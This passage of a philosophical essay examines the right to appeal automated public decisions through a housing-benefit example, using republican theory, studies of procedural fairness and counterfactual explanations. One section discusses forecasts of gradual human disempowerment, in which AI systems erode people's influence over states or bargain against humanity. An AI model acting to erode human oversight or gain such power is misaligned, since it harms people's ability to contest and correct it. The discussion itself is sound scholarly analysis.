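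A hearing is also more than a performance if the officer could have changed the result but had no good reason to. He reads Ruth's payslips, considers her argument, finds that she did earn too much and tells her why. The result stays the same, but her argument had a fair chance. A hearing seems to respect the person as long as a good argument would have changed the result. Separately, people can value this protection because it keeps officials from using their power however they like.

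### Whether the listener must be human

Estlund's court reporters are human, so a human listener is not enough. A program might do better if the council had a language model read Ruth's objection, check her paydays, answer each of her arguments and restore her benefit if she was right. Its behaviour, at least, would meet Waldron's demand for a tribunal that attends and responds. Waldron's ten requirements include a legally trained judicial officer, but his argument about respect depends more on the response than on who gives it.

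One reason to insist that a person hear Ruth is that respect is an attitude, and the program may have no attitudes. If nobody at the council learns what she said, her view has affected a result without anyone hearing it. A defender of the program can answer that the council owes her the respect and can show it through the system it chooses. People call an official letter considerate or rude without knowing who drafted it. A council that builds a system Ruth can correct shows her more respect than one that employs officers to repeat its first answer.

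That defence seems right when Ruth only wants to point out two dates. It is less convincing when the council suspects her of hiding income, because she may then want someone to believe her. A program can rate her account as credible and restore her money, but that may not replace having a person listen to her and accept that she was honest. An accused claimant therefore has a stronger case for dealing with a person, even if the program judges honesty just as well.

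Waldron values arguments like Ruth's about the one-off training payment partly because they let people take an active part in how they are governed. But if the program answers Ruth and closes the file, no official learns that the rule may need a different interpretation. The program would have to pass new arguments on to whoever is responsible for the rules.

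## Contestation as a restraint on power

Suppose the head of Ruth's benefits office is kind, and when he hears that the software has wrongly stopped someone's money, he restores it before the rent is due. No rule obliges him to do this, and claimants have no right of appeal. One tradition in political philosophy holds that Ruth is therefore less free than she should be, even though she has never gone without money she needed.

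### Freedom and the kindly master

Philosophers call this tradition republican, after the Roman republic. Philip Pettit, in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, compares it with two other accounts of what makes a choice free. Thomas Hobbes thought people are unfree only when something stops them from doing what they want. Isaiah Berlin objected that, on this view, a prisoner could free himself by learning to like prison. Berlin thought a choice is free only if every door is open, including those the person doesn't want to use. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who can shut the doors when he likes. A doorkeeper who leaves them open only because he is in a good mood has what Pettit calls standby control.

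Freedom in this sense is non-domination, which means not being subject to another's will, even a benevolent one. The Romans' example was a slave with a kindly master. A modern example is an employee whose boss can dismiss her whenever he likes. She is dominated even if he never uses this power and wishes he didn't have it. The more easily and safely one person can interfere in another's choices, the more he dominates her.

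As a rough test of freedom, Pettit asks whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Although the manager has never threatened anyone, Ruth has reason to thank him rather warmly and to think twice before complaining about his office to the local paper.

A sceptic will say that this is only a worry about risk, since a kind manager may retire or his mood may change. A republican can answer with a variation on Berlin's prisoner example. If freedom were just a low chance of interference, Ruth could make herself freer by flattering the manager, but having to flatter him is a sign that she isn't free. This seems right, though it leaves open how many extra wrong decisions we should accept for the sake of non-domination.

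### Why an unused appeal can protect

Suppose claimants can now appeal to a tribunal that the council doesn't control. The manager behaves as before, nobody appeals, and every payment stays the same. But if he stopped Ruth's benefit out of spite, he would have to justify it under the scheme's rules to people who could reverse it. Domination depends on what he could get away with, so the tribunal reduces it as soon as it opens.

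Suppose the software makes no mistakes, but Ruth cannot appeal its decisions. She gets the right amount of money because the council wants her to have it, and if the council changed its mind, she could do nothing. Republican thinkers used to call such power arbitrary, meaning that it follows the holder's own will. For Pettit, a state's power stops being arbitrary when the people subject to it set the terms of its use and can enforce them.

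*Depoliticizing Democracy* (2004) compares citizens with the editors of a newspaper. An editor sometimes rejects or rewrites an article, which is interventional control. More often her control is inhibitory, because writers anticipate her objections and censor themselves. She also has virtual control over articles that she prints unchanged, since she could have stopped them and shares responsibility for them. Claimants can have all three kinds of control over a council, and only the first requires them to appeal.

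A right of appeal restrains a council only if the council expects people to appeal when it misbehaves. Suppose unlawfully stopping a payment saves the council £400, and losing an appeal means repaying that £400 and paying £600 for the hearing. A cynical council would gain if fewer than 40% of the people affected appealed and won. That is a high rate to expect from people who are short of money. If one successful appeal obliged the council to repay everyone it had treated the same way, a few determined claimants would be enough to deter it.

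A lack of appeals could therefore mean that the council is behaving well because it would otherwise be caught, or that claimants don't know they can appeal or don't dare to. Pettit says that law can't prevent domination unless people are brave enough to assert their rights. A council could ask a sample of claimants whether they know how to appeal and would be afraid to.

An appeal can still restrain power when the claimant loses. Every law or policy will disappoint someone, so Pettit proposes a "tough-luck test". A law or policy passes if the people who lose can reasonably put it down to bad luck, rather than having to suspect that the authorities were hostile or indifferent to them. He designed the test for the way governments make and impose laws, but it suits benefit decisions too. If an independent tribunal turns Ruth down for a reason that it applies to everyone, she has less cause to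 think that somebody at the council is hostile to her.

### Whose power the software is

Pettit holds that only an agent can dominate people, whether that agent is a person or an organised body such as a company. A flood that keeps Ruth from work restricts what she can do, but it doesn't subject her to anyone's will. The software that stops her benefit is probably more like the flood than like a master, but the council that chose the software is an agent. The republican complaint is about the council's power, so it applies whether the council uses machines or clerks.

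Machines can increase that power. In *Algorithmic Rule By Law*, Nathalie Smuha studies public authorities in the European Union that use algorithms to make or inform administrative decisions. She argues that turning a written law into code involves legal and political choices, even if it looks like technical work. In Ruth's case, someone decided that "wages" meant her pay for May. Once the system is running, the authority can change its settings overnight "at the push of a button", affecting everyone at once, without persuading its officials or even telling them. If the system is opaque, courts and legislators will also struggle to see how it applies the law.

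Smuha describes two ways governments could come to abuse automated decisions. A government might deliberately write code that favours its supporters and disadvantages dissidents or minorities. Or a well-meaning government might carelessly build a system that a worse successor could abuse. A system's good record is therefore little comfort, because the next government can change the settings on which its accuracy depends.

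Smuha also distinguishes the harm a biased system does to a person or a group from the harm it does to society. People who will never claim housing benefit still have an interest in living under a state that doesn't use its power arbitrarily. She warns that laws designed to protect individuals may not protect this wider interest. Ruth's appeal could help protect it, but only if other people can find out what the tribunal decided and the council has to follow the ruling in later cases.

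Other philosophers are more concerned about legitimacy, which is roughly the right to exercise public power. John Danaher's "threat of algocracy" is the danger that public decisions lose legitimacy, even if they improve, as algorithms leave people fewer opportunities to take part in them or understand them. Seth Lazar argues that those who use such systems to exercise power must be able to explain their decisions to the political community, so that its members can tell whether the power is legitimate. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) draws on Lazar's work to argue that automated systems affect what people may know and do, especially when institutions use them to decide eligibility.

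Lazar's duty requires more of the council than a letter about Ruth's paydays. She needs that letter to argue her case, but voters and journalists need to know how the software treats all claimants, including those who never ask for a letter.

### Officials who can refuse

An appeal restrains the council from outside, but its own staff can restrain it too. Suppose a new manager wants to punish families who complained to the newspaper, and orders 30 caseworkers to stop their benefits. Some will obey, but others may refuse, lose the file, ask for the order in writing or call a journalist. If each has a 5% chance of reporting the order, and they act independently, the chance that at least one reports it is about 79%. If the manager needs only three technicians to change the software, the chance is about 14%. Real colleagues can frighten or embolden one another, so they don't act independently,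 but an order is generally harder to keep secret when more people have to carry it out.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve their citizens for two reasons. Citizens steer the state openly, for example by voting, and the state needs them to work, pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars. This second influence may be the more important, but it is easy to overlook because nobody has lived without it. Even a dictator needs people in his security forces, and they can question or refuse orders. The paper cites states that live on oil revenue as a partial precedent for losing this influence, since their governments depend less on taxpayers and can be less responsive to them.

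If AI replaces officials, it removes both their labour and their capacity to object. Governments may see that as an advantage. As Kulveit and colleagues observe, AI systems that remain under control don't take bribes, build up power of their own, or challenge authority out of personal conviction. Developers could train a model to refuse unlawful instructions, but a council that disliked its refusals might buy a different model.

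The capacity to refuse can do harm. A clerk who can stall an unlawful order can also stall the claims of people he looks down on, and Kulveit and colleagues accept that automated government might be more efficient and less corrupt. In ordinary years, independent-minded officials might do more harm than good. But they matter most as a restraint in rare emergencies, when the orders are at their worst, and an average over ordinary years would miss that benefit.

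This gives the council a reason to keep its sign-off officer however many errors he catches. He might miss half of them and still notice that every claimant whose payments were stopped had complained to the newspaper. He couldn't notice this if his screen showed only dates and sums. Someone who reviewed changes to the software's rules could spot an unlawful instruction more easily than he can. Software can also keep a record of such changes, whereas a spoken order leaves none, but the record restrains nobody unless people outside the office can read it.

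### How far the loss could go

Kulveit and colleagues go much further, arguing that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, and perhaps even die out, without any AI system seizing power. Companies that profit from replacing workers would spend some of the money on changing laws and public opinion, which would make the next replacement easier. Elections would continue, but politicians would ask AI systems what to propose and even what the law was. Officials might need another AI system to review an AI's decision. Ruth could still appeal at that point, but the tribunal might have to rely on software much like the software she was challenging to judge her case.

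*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how institutions come to treat human judgement as a costly delay and bypass it, which leaves people less able to exercise it the next time. In this scenario, people keep their votes and formal authority but can no longer contest automated decisions.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks that in forecasts like that of Kulveit and colleagues, technology determines everything. Feedback loops in these forecasts only make things worse, he says, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects some people to organise against AI and others to organise against them, while countries adopt AI at different speeds. Trends could then reverse or branch.

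This criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that the pressures on one system spread to the others, but that doesn't establish how strong the opposition would be. The opposition Jedlička expects would consist largely of people contesting AI, so it is more likely to succeed where they still have courts, newspapers and sympathetic officials to help them.

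*How to Count AIs* (2026), an article on legal liability for AI agents, points out that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that these powers are enough to protect them. In its model, institutions protect humans only while an AI's dependence on them and what it would lose from conflict together exceed the share that humans need. An AI that bargains with humanity is very different from a council's benefits software, but people's rights against a council are also safer when the council would lose something by violating them.

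All these forecasts are speculative. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the more modest claim that delegation may reduce people's influence if they become dependent on AI systems and no longer have practical ways to contest or replace them. This is easier to accept, and a council could check whether it is happening by finding out whether its staff can still run housing benefit for a month without the software.

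### Human officials dominate too

The original kindly master was human, as were the officials republicans have feared ever since. In *Disability and Domination*, O'Shea uses republican ideas to analyse the legal and institutional power that people with mental disorders or cognitive disabilities face. He points out that exposure to arbitrary interference can make people fearful and servile.

This objection defeats the idea that non-domination requires a person to make the decision. Adding an officer who can change results as he pleases may only give Ruth another person to please. If an appeals officer can show mercy, such as letting her repay slowly, or refuse it for no reason, she depends on his goodwill just as she did on the manager's. Republicans therefore have a reason to want him to record his reasons and to let her challenge them. The objection doesn't weaken the case for an appeal,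 because a claimant can need protection from a person or from an organisation that uses software.

### Courts, elections and audits

The council may already be under enough control without individual appeals, because voters can remove its leaders, courts can strike down its policies, and auditors can test its software.

Pettit offers a partial answer in which elections and contestation serve different purposes. Politicians who compete for votes have a reason to look for policies that serve the public, so elections help prevent a government from missing good ideas. Elections are worse at stopping it from adopting bad ones that suit a majority or a well-connected few. Claimants whose employers pay them every four weeks are unlikely to swing an election, and most voters will never hear about their problem. These claimants need a way to object that doesn't depend on their numbers, and someone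 other than the politicians who made the policy has to hear the objection.

The idea is old. In a keynote handout, Pettit (2024) describes how Roman citizens could appeal to their tribunes and how the courts operated without direct control by officials. In *Two-Dimensional Democracy, National and International*, Pettit (2005) writes that few of us would call a country a democracy if its courts weren't independent, even if its elections were impeccable.

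But his argument doesn't show that every automated decision needs its own appeal. He lists courts, tribunals, ombudsmen, the media and street protest among the means of contestation. He also wants governments to consult people beforehand and accept constitutional limits, so that fewer decisions need challenging. He offers these institutions as examples rather than settled republican doctrine. *Non-domination and Political Institutions* (2015) calls republican democracy a "contested concept" in its subtitle.

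The council could therefore replace some appeals with other restraints, such as a strong ombudsman and published audits. These might be enough for a £30 parking fine. They are a poor substitute for an appeal when Ruth could lose her home, because an auditor chooses what to examine and a court case may take longer than her landlord will wait. She needs a process that she can start herself and that can help her in time.

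### Appeals that make a bad system look fair

A more troubling objection is that appeals can protect the council from criticism. The council can answer any complaint about the software by saying that claimants are free to appeal. It can present a low number of appeals as a sign that claimants are satisfied, and quietly pay the few who persist. Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits affair both went on for years while people had formal rights of appeal. Ben Green worries that weak human oversight makes a bad system look safe to use, and the same worry applies to appeals.

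Ji describes something similar in important life choices made with AI. A person who accepts a recommendation, complies with it or fails to appeal appears to have made a meaningful choice, although the system may have framed her options in ways she can't examine. A benefit decision is different from choosing a career, but the council may also read Ruth's silence as agreement when she couldn't see what there was to dispute.

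A republican can reply that a sham appeal doesn't restrain anyone, so it leaves the council's power as arbitrary as before. That is true, but a genuine appeal can also hide a bad system. If Ruth wins and gets her money back, she may have no reason to campaign against the software. The claimants most able to organise may also be the most likely to win, so the council could lose its best critics by repaying a few people. Publishing the results and letting claimants bring a case together would help. Even then, an appeal that works well for individuals might reduce the pressure on the council to fix the cause of the errors.

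This is a serious drawback, but it rarely justifies abolishing appeals. Without an appeal, Ruth would have to lose her home so that other people might get angry enough to demand reform. The drawback is a much better reason not to treat an appeals process as proof that the software is fair.

### Part of being free

On one account, being able to contest a decision has instrumental value because appeals deter officials from making wrongful stops. If that were its only value, the council could drop the appeal once it had software that never made a wrongful stop.

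Pettit's account implies the stronger claim that being able to challenge the council is part of Ruth's freedom from its arbitrary power, much as having a lock that only you can open is part of having a private room, even if nobody ever tries the door. The value of being able to challenge the council is therefore constitutive, which is why it remains even when the software is perfect and nobody appeals.

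But a restraint other than an appeal might also keep the council's power in check, just as a different lock would keep the room private. In that respect, the value of an appeal is closer to instrumental than the value of a hearing would be if respect for Ruth required one. The answer therefore lies somewhere between the two. Being free includes having some effective way to contest public power, but the right form depends on what works.

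The restraint could even be a program. Software run by an independent tribunal and able to overrule the council would limit the council's power more than a sympathetic officer whom the manager could sack. If the council ran that software itself, it could change it as easily as the program that makes its decisions.

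## Whether people value procedure apart from the errors it corrects

If being able to challenge the council is part of Ruth's freedom, she has a reason to want an appeal even when the software is nearly always right. But her own reason for wanting one might only be that the council sometimes gets her wages wrong. Researchers can test which reason people have by varying how often a system makes mistakes and seeing whether people's wish for an appeal changes too.

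### What the test predicts

Consider a qualified job applicant whose application goes through an automated screen. Let e be the chance that the screen wrongly rejects her, s the chance that an appeal then puts this right, and V what a fair shot at the job is worth to her. If she wants the appeal only to correct errors, its value to her is:

e × s × V

If the rate of wrongful rejections, e, triples, the appeal becomes worth three times as much, as long as s and V stay the same. If she also wants the appeal because being able to object is part of being taken seriously, some of its value won't depend on e.

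Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, ran this test with 1,919 people in the United States who were looking for work. Each person saw eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and chose which system in each pair they would rather be judged by. The researchers set six features of every system at random, independently of one another:

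- who decides: the AI alone, a human choosing among applicants who pass an AI screen, or a human who receives the AI's suggestions
- the share of qualified applicants the system wrongly rejects: 10%, 20% or 30%
- whether applicants get a meaningful explanation
- whether they can ask for a human evaluation from the start (an opt-out)
- whether a human will review a rejection again (an appeal)
- whether the system has an independent bias audit.

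In a conjoint experiment, systems with and without an appeal are, on average, alike in every other respect, so the difference in how often people choose them measures the effect of the appeal.

In one pair, the first system let the AI decide alone, gave no explanation and wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants. The second had a human decide and gave an explanation, but wrongly rejected 30%. The two were otherwise the same. Anyone who chose the second accepted 20 more wrongful rejections per 100 qualified applicants in return for a human decision and an explanation. If the average effects in the study can be added together, about 63% of people would choose the second system.

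### What the job seekers chose

An effect of 0.156 means that people chose systems with that feature about 16 percentage points more often than systems without it.

| Feature | Average effect on choice | Change in the effect as errors rise from 10% to 30% | 90% confidence interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | 0.272 | −0.046 | −0.067 to −0.025 |
| Appeal | 0.156 | +0.001 | −0.020 to 0.022 |
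| Opt-out | 0.129 | +0.005 | −0.016 to 0.026 |
| Explanation | 0.128 | +0.010 | −0.011 to 0.030 |
| Bias audit | 0.068 | +0.012 | −0.009 to 0.032 |

Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% had an effect of 0.285, which is statistically indistinguishable from the effect of involving a human. Wang and colleagues warn that the effects are not rates of exchange, so they can't be used to work out how many extra errors an applicant would accept in return for an appeal. The effects are also averages, which a minority with strong feelings can pull away from what most people prefer.

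The appeal's effect hardly changed with the error rate. If its whole value came from correcting errors, an effect averaging 0.156 should have ranged from about 0.078 at the lowest error rate to 0.234 at the highest.

A small or noisy study can miss a real change, so the researchers used an equivalence test. Before examining the data, they decided that a change of up to 0.05 in either direction would be too small to matter. They then checked whether the 90% confidence interval, roughly the range of changes compatible with the data, lay entirely within those limits. It did for the appeal, the opt-out and the audit, and for explanation, which they analysed separately. The appeal and the opt-out would also have passed with limits of 0.03.

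The same limits leave more room for error correction in some features than in others. Suppose part of a feature's value rises in proportion to errors and the rest stays constant. At the top of the interval, error correction could then account for about 14% of the appeal's average effect and nearly half of the audit's. The study therefore provides much weaker evidence about why people want audits, which in any case look for unequal treatment of groups rather than the total number of mistakes.

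Human involvement failed the test because its interval extends beyond −0.05. Its advantage was nearly the same at the two lower error rates (0.285 and 0.289) and fell to 0.239 at the highest, whereas it should rise with the error rate if people want a human to correct errors. The drop may only reflect measuring the advantage in percentage points. A feature that triples the odds of being chosen lifts a system from 50% to 75%, a gain of 25 points, but lifts a less popular system from 20% to only about 43%, a gain of 23. Systems with many errors start out less popular. When Wang and colleagues measured the effect in odds, the change was no longer significant. They conclude only that they couldn't establish that the change was negligible, not that people want a human less as errors rise.

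### Other explanations for the steady effect

These results count strongly against the simplest error-correction view, in which applicants think an appeal is equally likely to succeed whatever the error rate. But Wang and colleagues point out that people may doubt that an appeal will work in a system full of mistakes. Suppose an applicant cares only about errors, and expects a 60% chance of success when the error rate is 10% but only 20% when it is 30%. The appeal is then worth the same to her in both systems, because 0.1 × 0.6 and 0.3 × 0.2 both equal 0.06. Survey respondents were told that a human would review the decision, but not how often such reviews changed the outcome.

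This would explain the result only if trust in appeals fell at exactly the rate that cancels the growing need for them, which would be something of a coincidence. It also doesn't fit the opt-out result. Applicants who choose a human from the start never face the AI, so the opt-out should have become more attractive as the AI got worse, but it didn't. However, people may have assumed that an employer who tolerates bad software also has careless recruiters. They could also have taken an appeal as a sign that the system made fewer errors than stated.

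A rejected applicant may also want an appeal when the rejection was correct, because a second look might get her the job anyway. This motive is practical but unrelated to errors, so it needn't grow stronger as errors become more common. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, similarly propose that people may want human reviewers because humans seem easier to influence than algorithms. In their online study, people with a greater desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review. So people who want procedure regardless of the error rate don't necessarily want it for the sake of respect.

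Alternatively, respondents may have just counted the features they liked. Their average payment of £0.84, at about £10.22 an hour, implies that they spent roughly five minutes on the survey, in which each person compared 16 systems with six features each. Few people would multiply the chance of a wrongful rejection by the chance of a successful appeal at that speed. Wang and colleagues checked for carelessness and found that leaving out the fastest respondents hardly changed the results, and that 92% of people correctly remembered that the error rate had varied. But even careful respondents could have added up the features they liked without considering how those features work together.

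One result suggests that some people valued the option to ask for a human apart from the errors it could correct. The option should be worth less when a human already makes the decision, but it was worth the same as when the AI decided alone. Some applicants may have wanted to avoid even the AI's suggestions, but that seems unlikely to make up the difference exactly. A survey that stated how often appeals succeed, and included appeals that never succeed, could separate these explanations.

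The choices were also hypothetical, and nobody could reject both systems. Respondents came from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, so they don't represent job seekers in general. The appeals required nothing of respondents, whereas a real appeal takes time and effort and may fail. People who like an appeal on a list of features might not spend an evening writing one.

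### Having a say without influence

Older research on procedural justice, or how fair people think a process is, dealt more directly with the hope of influencing the decision. Wang and colleagues cite a 1990 study by Lind, Kanfer and Earley, which found that people judged a process fairer when they had a say, even if it came too late to change the decision. They also cite a 1977 study by Folger, which found that having a say reduced people's sense of injustice even when it didn't improve the result.

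These findings fit the view that people value being heard for more than its effect on the outcome. But people can judge a procedure fair without giving anything up for it. Someone can think a late hearing fairer than no hearing and still be unwilling to wait a week for it. The hiring experiment is a stricter test, because choosing the system with an appeal sometimes meant accepting more errors.

*Self Appraisal 'Voice' and Perceptions of Justice* (2003) describes two studies in which people assessed their own written assignment. The researchers promised them one of three levels of influence over the final evaluation, chosen at random. People who appreciated having a voice were more likely to think they had received justice. However, the researchers could not randomly assign appreciation, and people may have appreciated having a voice more because they already thought the process was fair.

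People also like having some control over an algorithm. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2018 that people were far more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even when the adjustments allowed were too small to help much. Similarly, the students in Zurich favoured keeping a human in the loop even though their changes made the estimates slightly worse.

Other evidence suggests that people want explanations partly to catch mistakes. Nussberger and colleagues (2022) found that people wanted to be able to understand AI decisions at every level of accuracy tested, but thought this less important as accuracy rose. The hiring experiment found no such pattern for explanations, but its participants were choosing a system for themselves, while Nussberger's were judging many uses of AI as outside observers.

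Brockner and Wiesenfeld concluded in 1996 that people care most about fair procedure when the result goes against them. The job seekers in the experiment had not just been rejected by the systems they were comparing, so Ruth, whose benefit was stopped, might value an appeal more than they did.

### Why studies disagree about human involvement

In the hiring experiment, human involvement mattered more than any other procedural feature. Some earlier studies found that it hardly mattered at all.

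Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 267 people to read about Kim, whose online loan application a bank had rejected. Versions of the story differed in whether they included an explanation, a human overseer or a right to contest the decision. Readers then rated the fairness of the process on seven items, each from −3 to 3.

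The right to contest clearly raised these ratings, but human oversight had no detectable effect. The data were about seven times more likely if oversight made no difference than if it made one. An exploratory analysis suggested that oversight made the process seem slightly less consistent and more biased.

The right to contest had its largest effect on an item about whether the decision could be corrected, which isn't surprising, since those readers had just learned that Kim could challenge it. Ratings of whether Kim had a voice rose by about a point, from −1.84 to −0.81 or −0.65, depending on the type of appeal. These ratings were still negative, so although readers thought an appeal made the process fairer, they didn't think it gave Kim much of a say.

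One type of appeal let Kim object and supply new information before the original system reconsidered the decision. In the other, a different person made a fresh decision using the old information. Readers rated the two about equally fair overall, although they seemed to find the human review more ethical. The appeals differed in both who reviewed the decision and what information they used, so the comparison can't show how much the human added.

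Lyons, Wijenayake, Miller and Velloso studied reviews of refused loans in *What's the Appeal?* (2022). Yurrita and colleagues report that when participants in that study had to make trade-offs, they cared more about the type of review and how long it took than about who carried it out.

Other studies have produced results similar to the hiring experiment's. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 223 people about a city that uses AI to find illegal holiday rentals. In one version, the AI's result triggered a warning letter to the owner. In the other, the AI only flagged the property, and a civil servant used their own judgement to decide whether to send the letter. People rated the process with the civil servant about 1.25 points fairer on a seven-point scale.

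The two studies by Yurrita's teams both told a story about someone else and showed each participant only one version, so neither choice can explain why only one found an effect. The human's role is a more likely reason. The bank's employee stepped in only when the system had low confidence, so Kim's case might never have reached anyone, while the civil servant decided every flagged case. An earlier experiment, by a different Wang and co-authors, had a person supervise every algorithmic decision and also found no effect on perceived fairness. People may give little credit for human supervision compared with a decision made by a human.

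This explanation isn't certain, because one study was about a private loan and the other about a public authority that owners can't avoid. Yurrita and colleagues also asked participants what they thought of the decision-maker before asking about fairness, which may have drawn more of their attention to the human.

| Subject of the study | What the human did | What participants did | Result for human involvement |
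|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews of refused loans, 2022 | Reviewed a decision | Weighed the reviewer against speed and type of review | Mattered less than speed and type |
| A refused loan, 2023 | Checked low-confidence cases | Rated one process | No detectable effect |
| Illegal holiday rentals, 2025 | Decided after the AI flagged a property | Rated one process | Large increase in perceived fairness |
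| Hiring, 2026 | Decided with AI suggestions, or after an AI screen | Chose between two systems | Largest effect of any procedural feature |

Waiting time may explain why the 2022 study differs from the hiring experiment. Participants in the 2022 study had to weigh a human reviewer against a faster answer, whereas the job seekers could have a human without waiting. Ruth might prefer a person and still choose an automated appeal that restores her benefit before her rent is due.

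The hiring experiment also suggests that people may respond to the words "human decides" without considering what the human can do. If an AI screens applicants first, nobody sees the ones it wrongly rejects. Yet this arrangement had an effect of 0.257, not far below the 0.287 for a human who gets the AI's suggestions and can see every application. The gap didn't widen as errors became more common, although only the second arrangement lets a person select an applicant the AI would reject.

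People's preference for a human decision-maker may also depend on how well each decision-maker performs. In a 2024 conjoint study, Bansak and Paulson varied performance and asked people about decisions affecting others. Wang and colleagues cite the study as evidence that people often prefer human decision-makers, but that this preference can change with performance and context.

The reasons for this preference are less clear. In the holiday rental study, people rated the process as more able, benevolent and honest when a civil servant was involved. Perceived ability and honesty helped explain the effect on fairness, while benevolence made no significant difference once those two were taken into account. Someone who wants a person involved because she seems better at the job wants her for the results, and may be mistaken, since human reviewers often make decisions worse. But the researchers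 didn't assign these opinions at random, and people who liked having a human there may have rated the process higher on everything.

### From what people want to what is valuable

These experiments are evidence against the claim that people affected by automated decisions care only about accuracy. They also give a council a reason to offer appeals, because it should take some account of what claimants want even if it doesn't understand why they want it.

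The council can't yet use these results to decide how much to spend. To judge whether a £150 interview is worth having, it would need to know what claimants would give up for one, and the job seekers gave up no money or time. Their situation also differed from Ruth's because they could apply to another employer.

People's behavior can be as hard to interpret as their stated preferences. On a five-point scale, the job seekers' intention to apply to employers that use AI in hiring averaged 3.24, while their agreement that such employers have the right to decide this way averaged 2.85. Some 7.8% doubted that right but intended to apply anyway. An employer with plenty of applicants therefore can't assume that they accept its methods. Likewise, Coglianese's eBay customers may return to the site without thinking its dispute system legitimate.

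Even a perfect measure of what people want wouldn't settle whether the value of an appeal is instrumental, intrinsic or constitutive. Wang and colleagues note that concern for standing, concern for dignity and distrust of unaccountable systems would all produce the pattern they found. Distrust is compatible with valuing appeals purely as a means, because an appeal might deter an employer from behaving badly. The experiment makes one instrumental explanation less likely, but it can't distinguish between the three kinds of value.

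People can also want an appeal that does them no good. Labelling the appeal "available" was enough to change participants' choices, though nobody had told them that it worked. An employer could therefore attract applicants by offering an appeal that never reverses a decision, and a council could raise its satisfaction scores by having people speak to a sympathetic officer who has no power to help. Perceived fairness alone therefore can't show that a procedure is good. Fairness ratings are more informative when participants know what the procedure can change.

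Indifference doesn't show that a procedure lacks value, either. A human decision that is valuable only because people like having one will lose its value if their discomfort with machines fades, as Huq expects. But if Pettit is right that people are freer when they can challenge those with power over them, an appeal will still make them freer after they have stopped asking for one, because a council's power over claimants doesn't become less arbitrary when they get used to it.

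## What a person must know in order to appeal

An appeal does little for Ruth if the council tells her only that her housing benefit has stopped. To write a useful objection, she has to know that stopping it was a decision made by the council's software, what data and rule the software used, and where to send her objection.

### What each piece of information reveals

The software could be wrong about her in four ways. It might use a wrong record, such as someone else's wages. It might apply a rule that differs from the scheme's. It might draw a wrong inference from correct data, such as that she is hiding income. Or its result might depend on an unlawful criterion, such as her race.

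| What the person learns | Error it can expose | What stays hidden without it |
|---|---|---|
| That there was a decision | None by itself | Every error |
| That software made it | None by itself | That other people may have the same problem |
| The data about her | Wrong record | A false entry that she didn't supply |
| The software's rule and the legal rule | Wrong rule | Any difference between the two |
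| The conclusion drawn, and how certain it was | Wrong inference | That the council suspects her of something |
| How the result changes if one fact changes, or how similar people fared | Unlawful criterion | Unequal treatment |
| How and by when to object, and with what evidence | None by itself | Nothing, but she can't get an error corrected |

Ruth can find the mistake only if she learns that the software compared monthly totals and that the scheme averages wages over the year. The data alone would not help her, because the payroll figure of £1,600 for May is correct.

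A person whose payments stop at least knows that something has happened, but a job applicant whom software ranks too low may assume that the employer found someone better and never ask why they were rejected.

Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) wrote *Challenging the Machine* after a workshop of officials, technology companies, researchers and advocates. They advise American government agencies to give notice twice. An agency should tell the public before it decides to automate, so that people can challenge the system before it harms large numbers of them. The agency should later tell each person that an automated process played a part in her case, and give her enough detail to understand the decision and know what to present against it.

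A probabilistic system will get some cases wrong even when everyone involved has done their job perfectly. A person whose case was decided wrongly may find no fault in the record or the rule. To appeal, she then has to bring a fact that the system never took into account.

### A true explanation that doesn't help

Organisations often explain automated decisions with a counterfactual, a statement of how the result would have changed if some fact had been different. A typical one is "We would have approved your loan if your income were £5,000 higher." A program usually finds it by searching for the smallest change to the application that would reverse the result. This takes little computation, doesn't require anyone to examine the model's inner workings, and gives an answer almost everyone can understand.

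A loan case adapted from Huang and Grote shows how such a statement can be true and still useless. Aisha earns £40,000 a year and pays £12,000 of it, or 30%, towards her debts. The bank lends to anyone whose debt payments are at most 40% of income. But its file still includes £6,000 a year for a car loan she has paid off. The software therefore puts her debt payments at £18,000, or 45%, and refuses her a mortgage.

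The bank could send her any of these explanations:

- She would have got the mortgage if her income were £5,000 higher.
- She would have got it if her yearly debt payments were £2,000 lower.
- She would have got it if her yearly debt payments were £16,000 or less.

All three correctly describe what the software would have done. The first would lead her to look for a better-paid job. The second may be worse, because she will probably think she has to cut her payments from £12,000 to £10,000. Only the third reveals the mistake, since she knows she already pays less than £16,000. It has the same content as the second but gives the level of the payments instead of the change.

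The method doesn't ensure that Aisha gets the third. Huang and Grote conclude that for errors like this, the bank should show applicants their records and ask them to confirm that the details are right. If Aisha sees "car loan, £6,000 a year", she can spot the error without a counterfactual.

### Enough for a review, or enough for a reversal

Huang and Grote define contestability by the information a person receives, so they have to say how strong that information must be. Information meets their "triggering standard" if it shows a serious possibility of error, which justifies a review, and their "overturn standard" if it is enough to reverse the decision. The bank's record of £18,000 would let Aisha trigger a review, and a letter from the car lender confirming that she had repaid the loan would probably get the refusal reversed.

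The paper adopts the less demanding triggering standard, which requires only enough information to start a review. This seems right at that stage, when the organisation holds most of the evidence. The standard also covers information that doesn't explain the decision, such as how uncertain the model was about a particular applicant. But the person may need more information before the review ends.

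Counterfactuals are most useful for challenging an unlawful criterion. If an employer's software would have given a rejected applicant an interview had she been white, with everything else unchanged, she has strong grounds for a review. But it is hard to get an employer to disclose this, because many counterfactuals are true of any one refusal and the employer can choose the ones that suit it. One explanation will rarely both help an applicant improve her application and show discrimination, since useful advice concerns things she can change, while evidence of discrimination mostly concerns things she can't.

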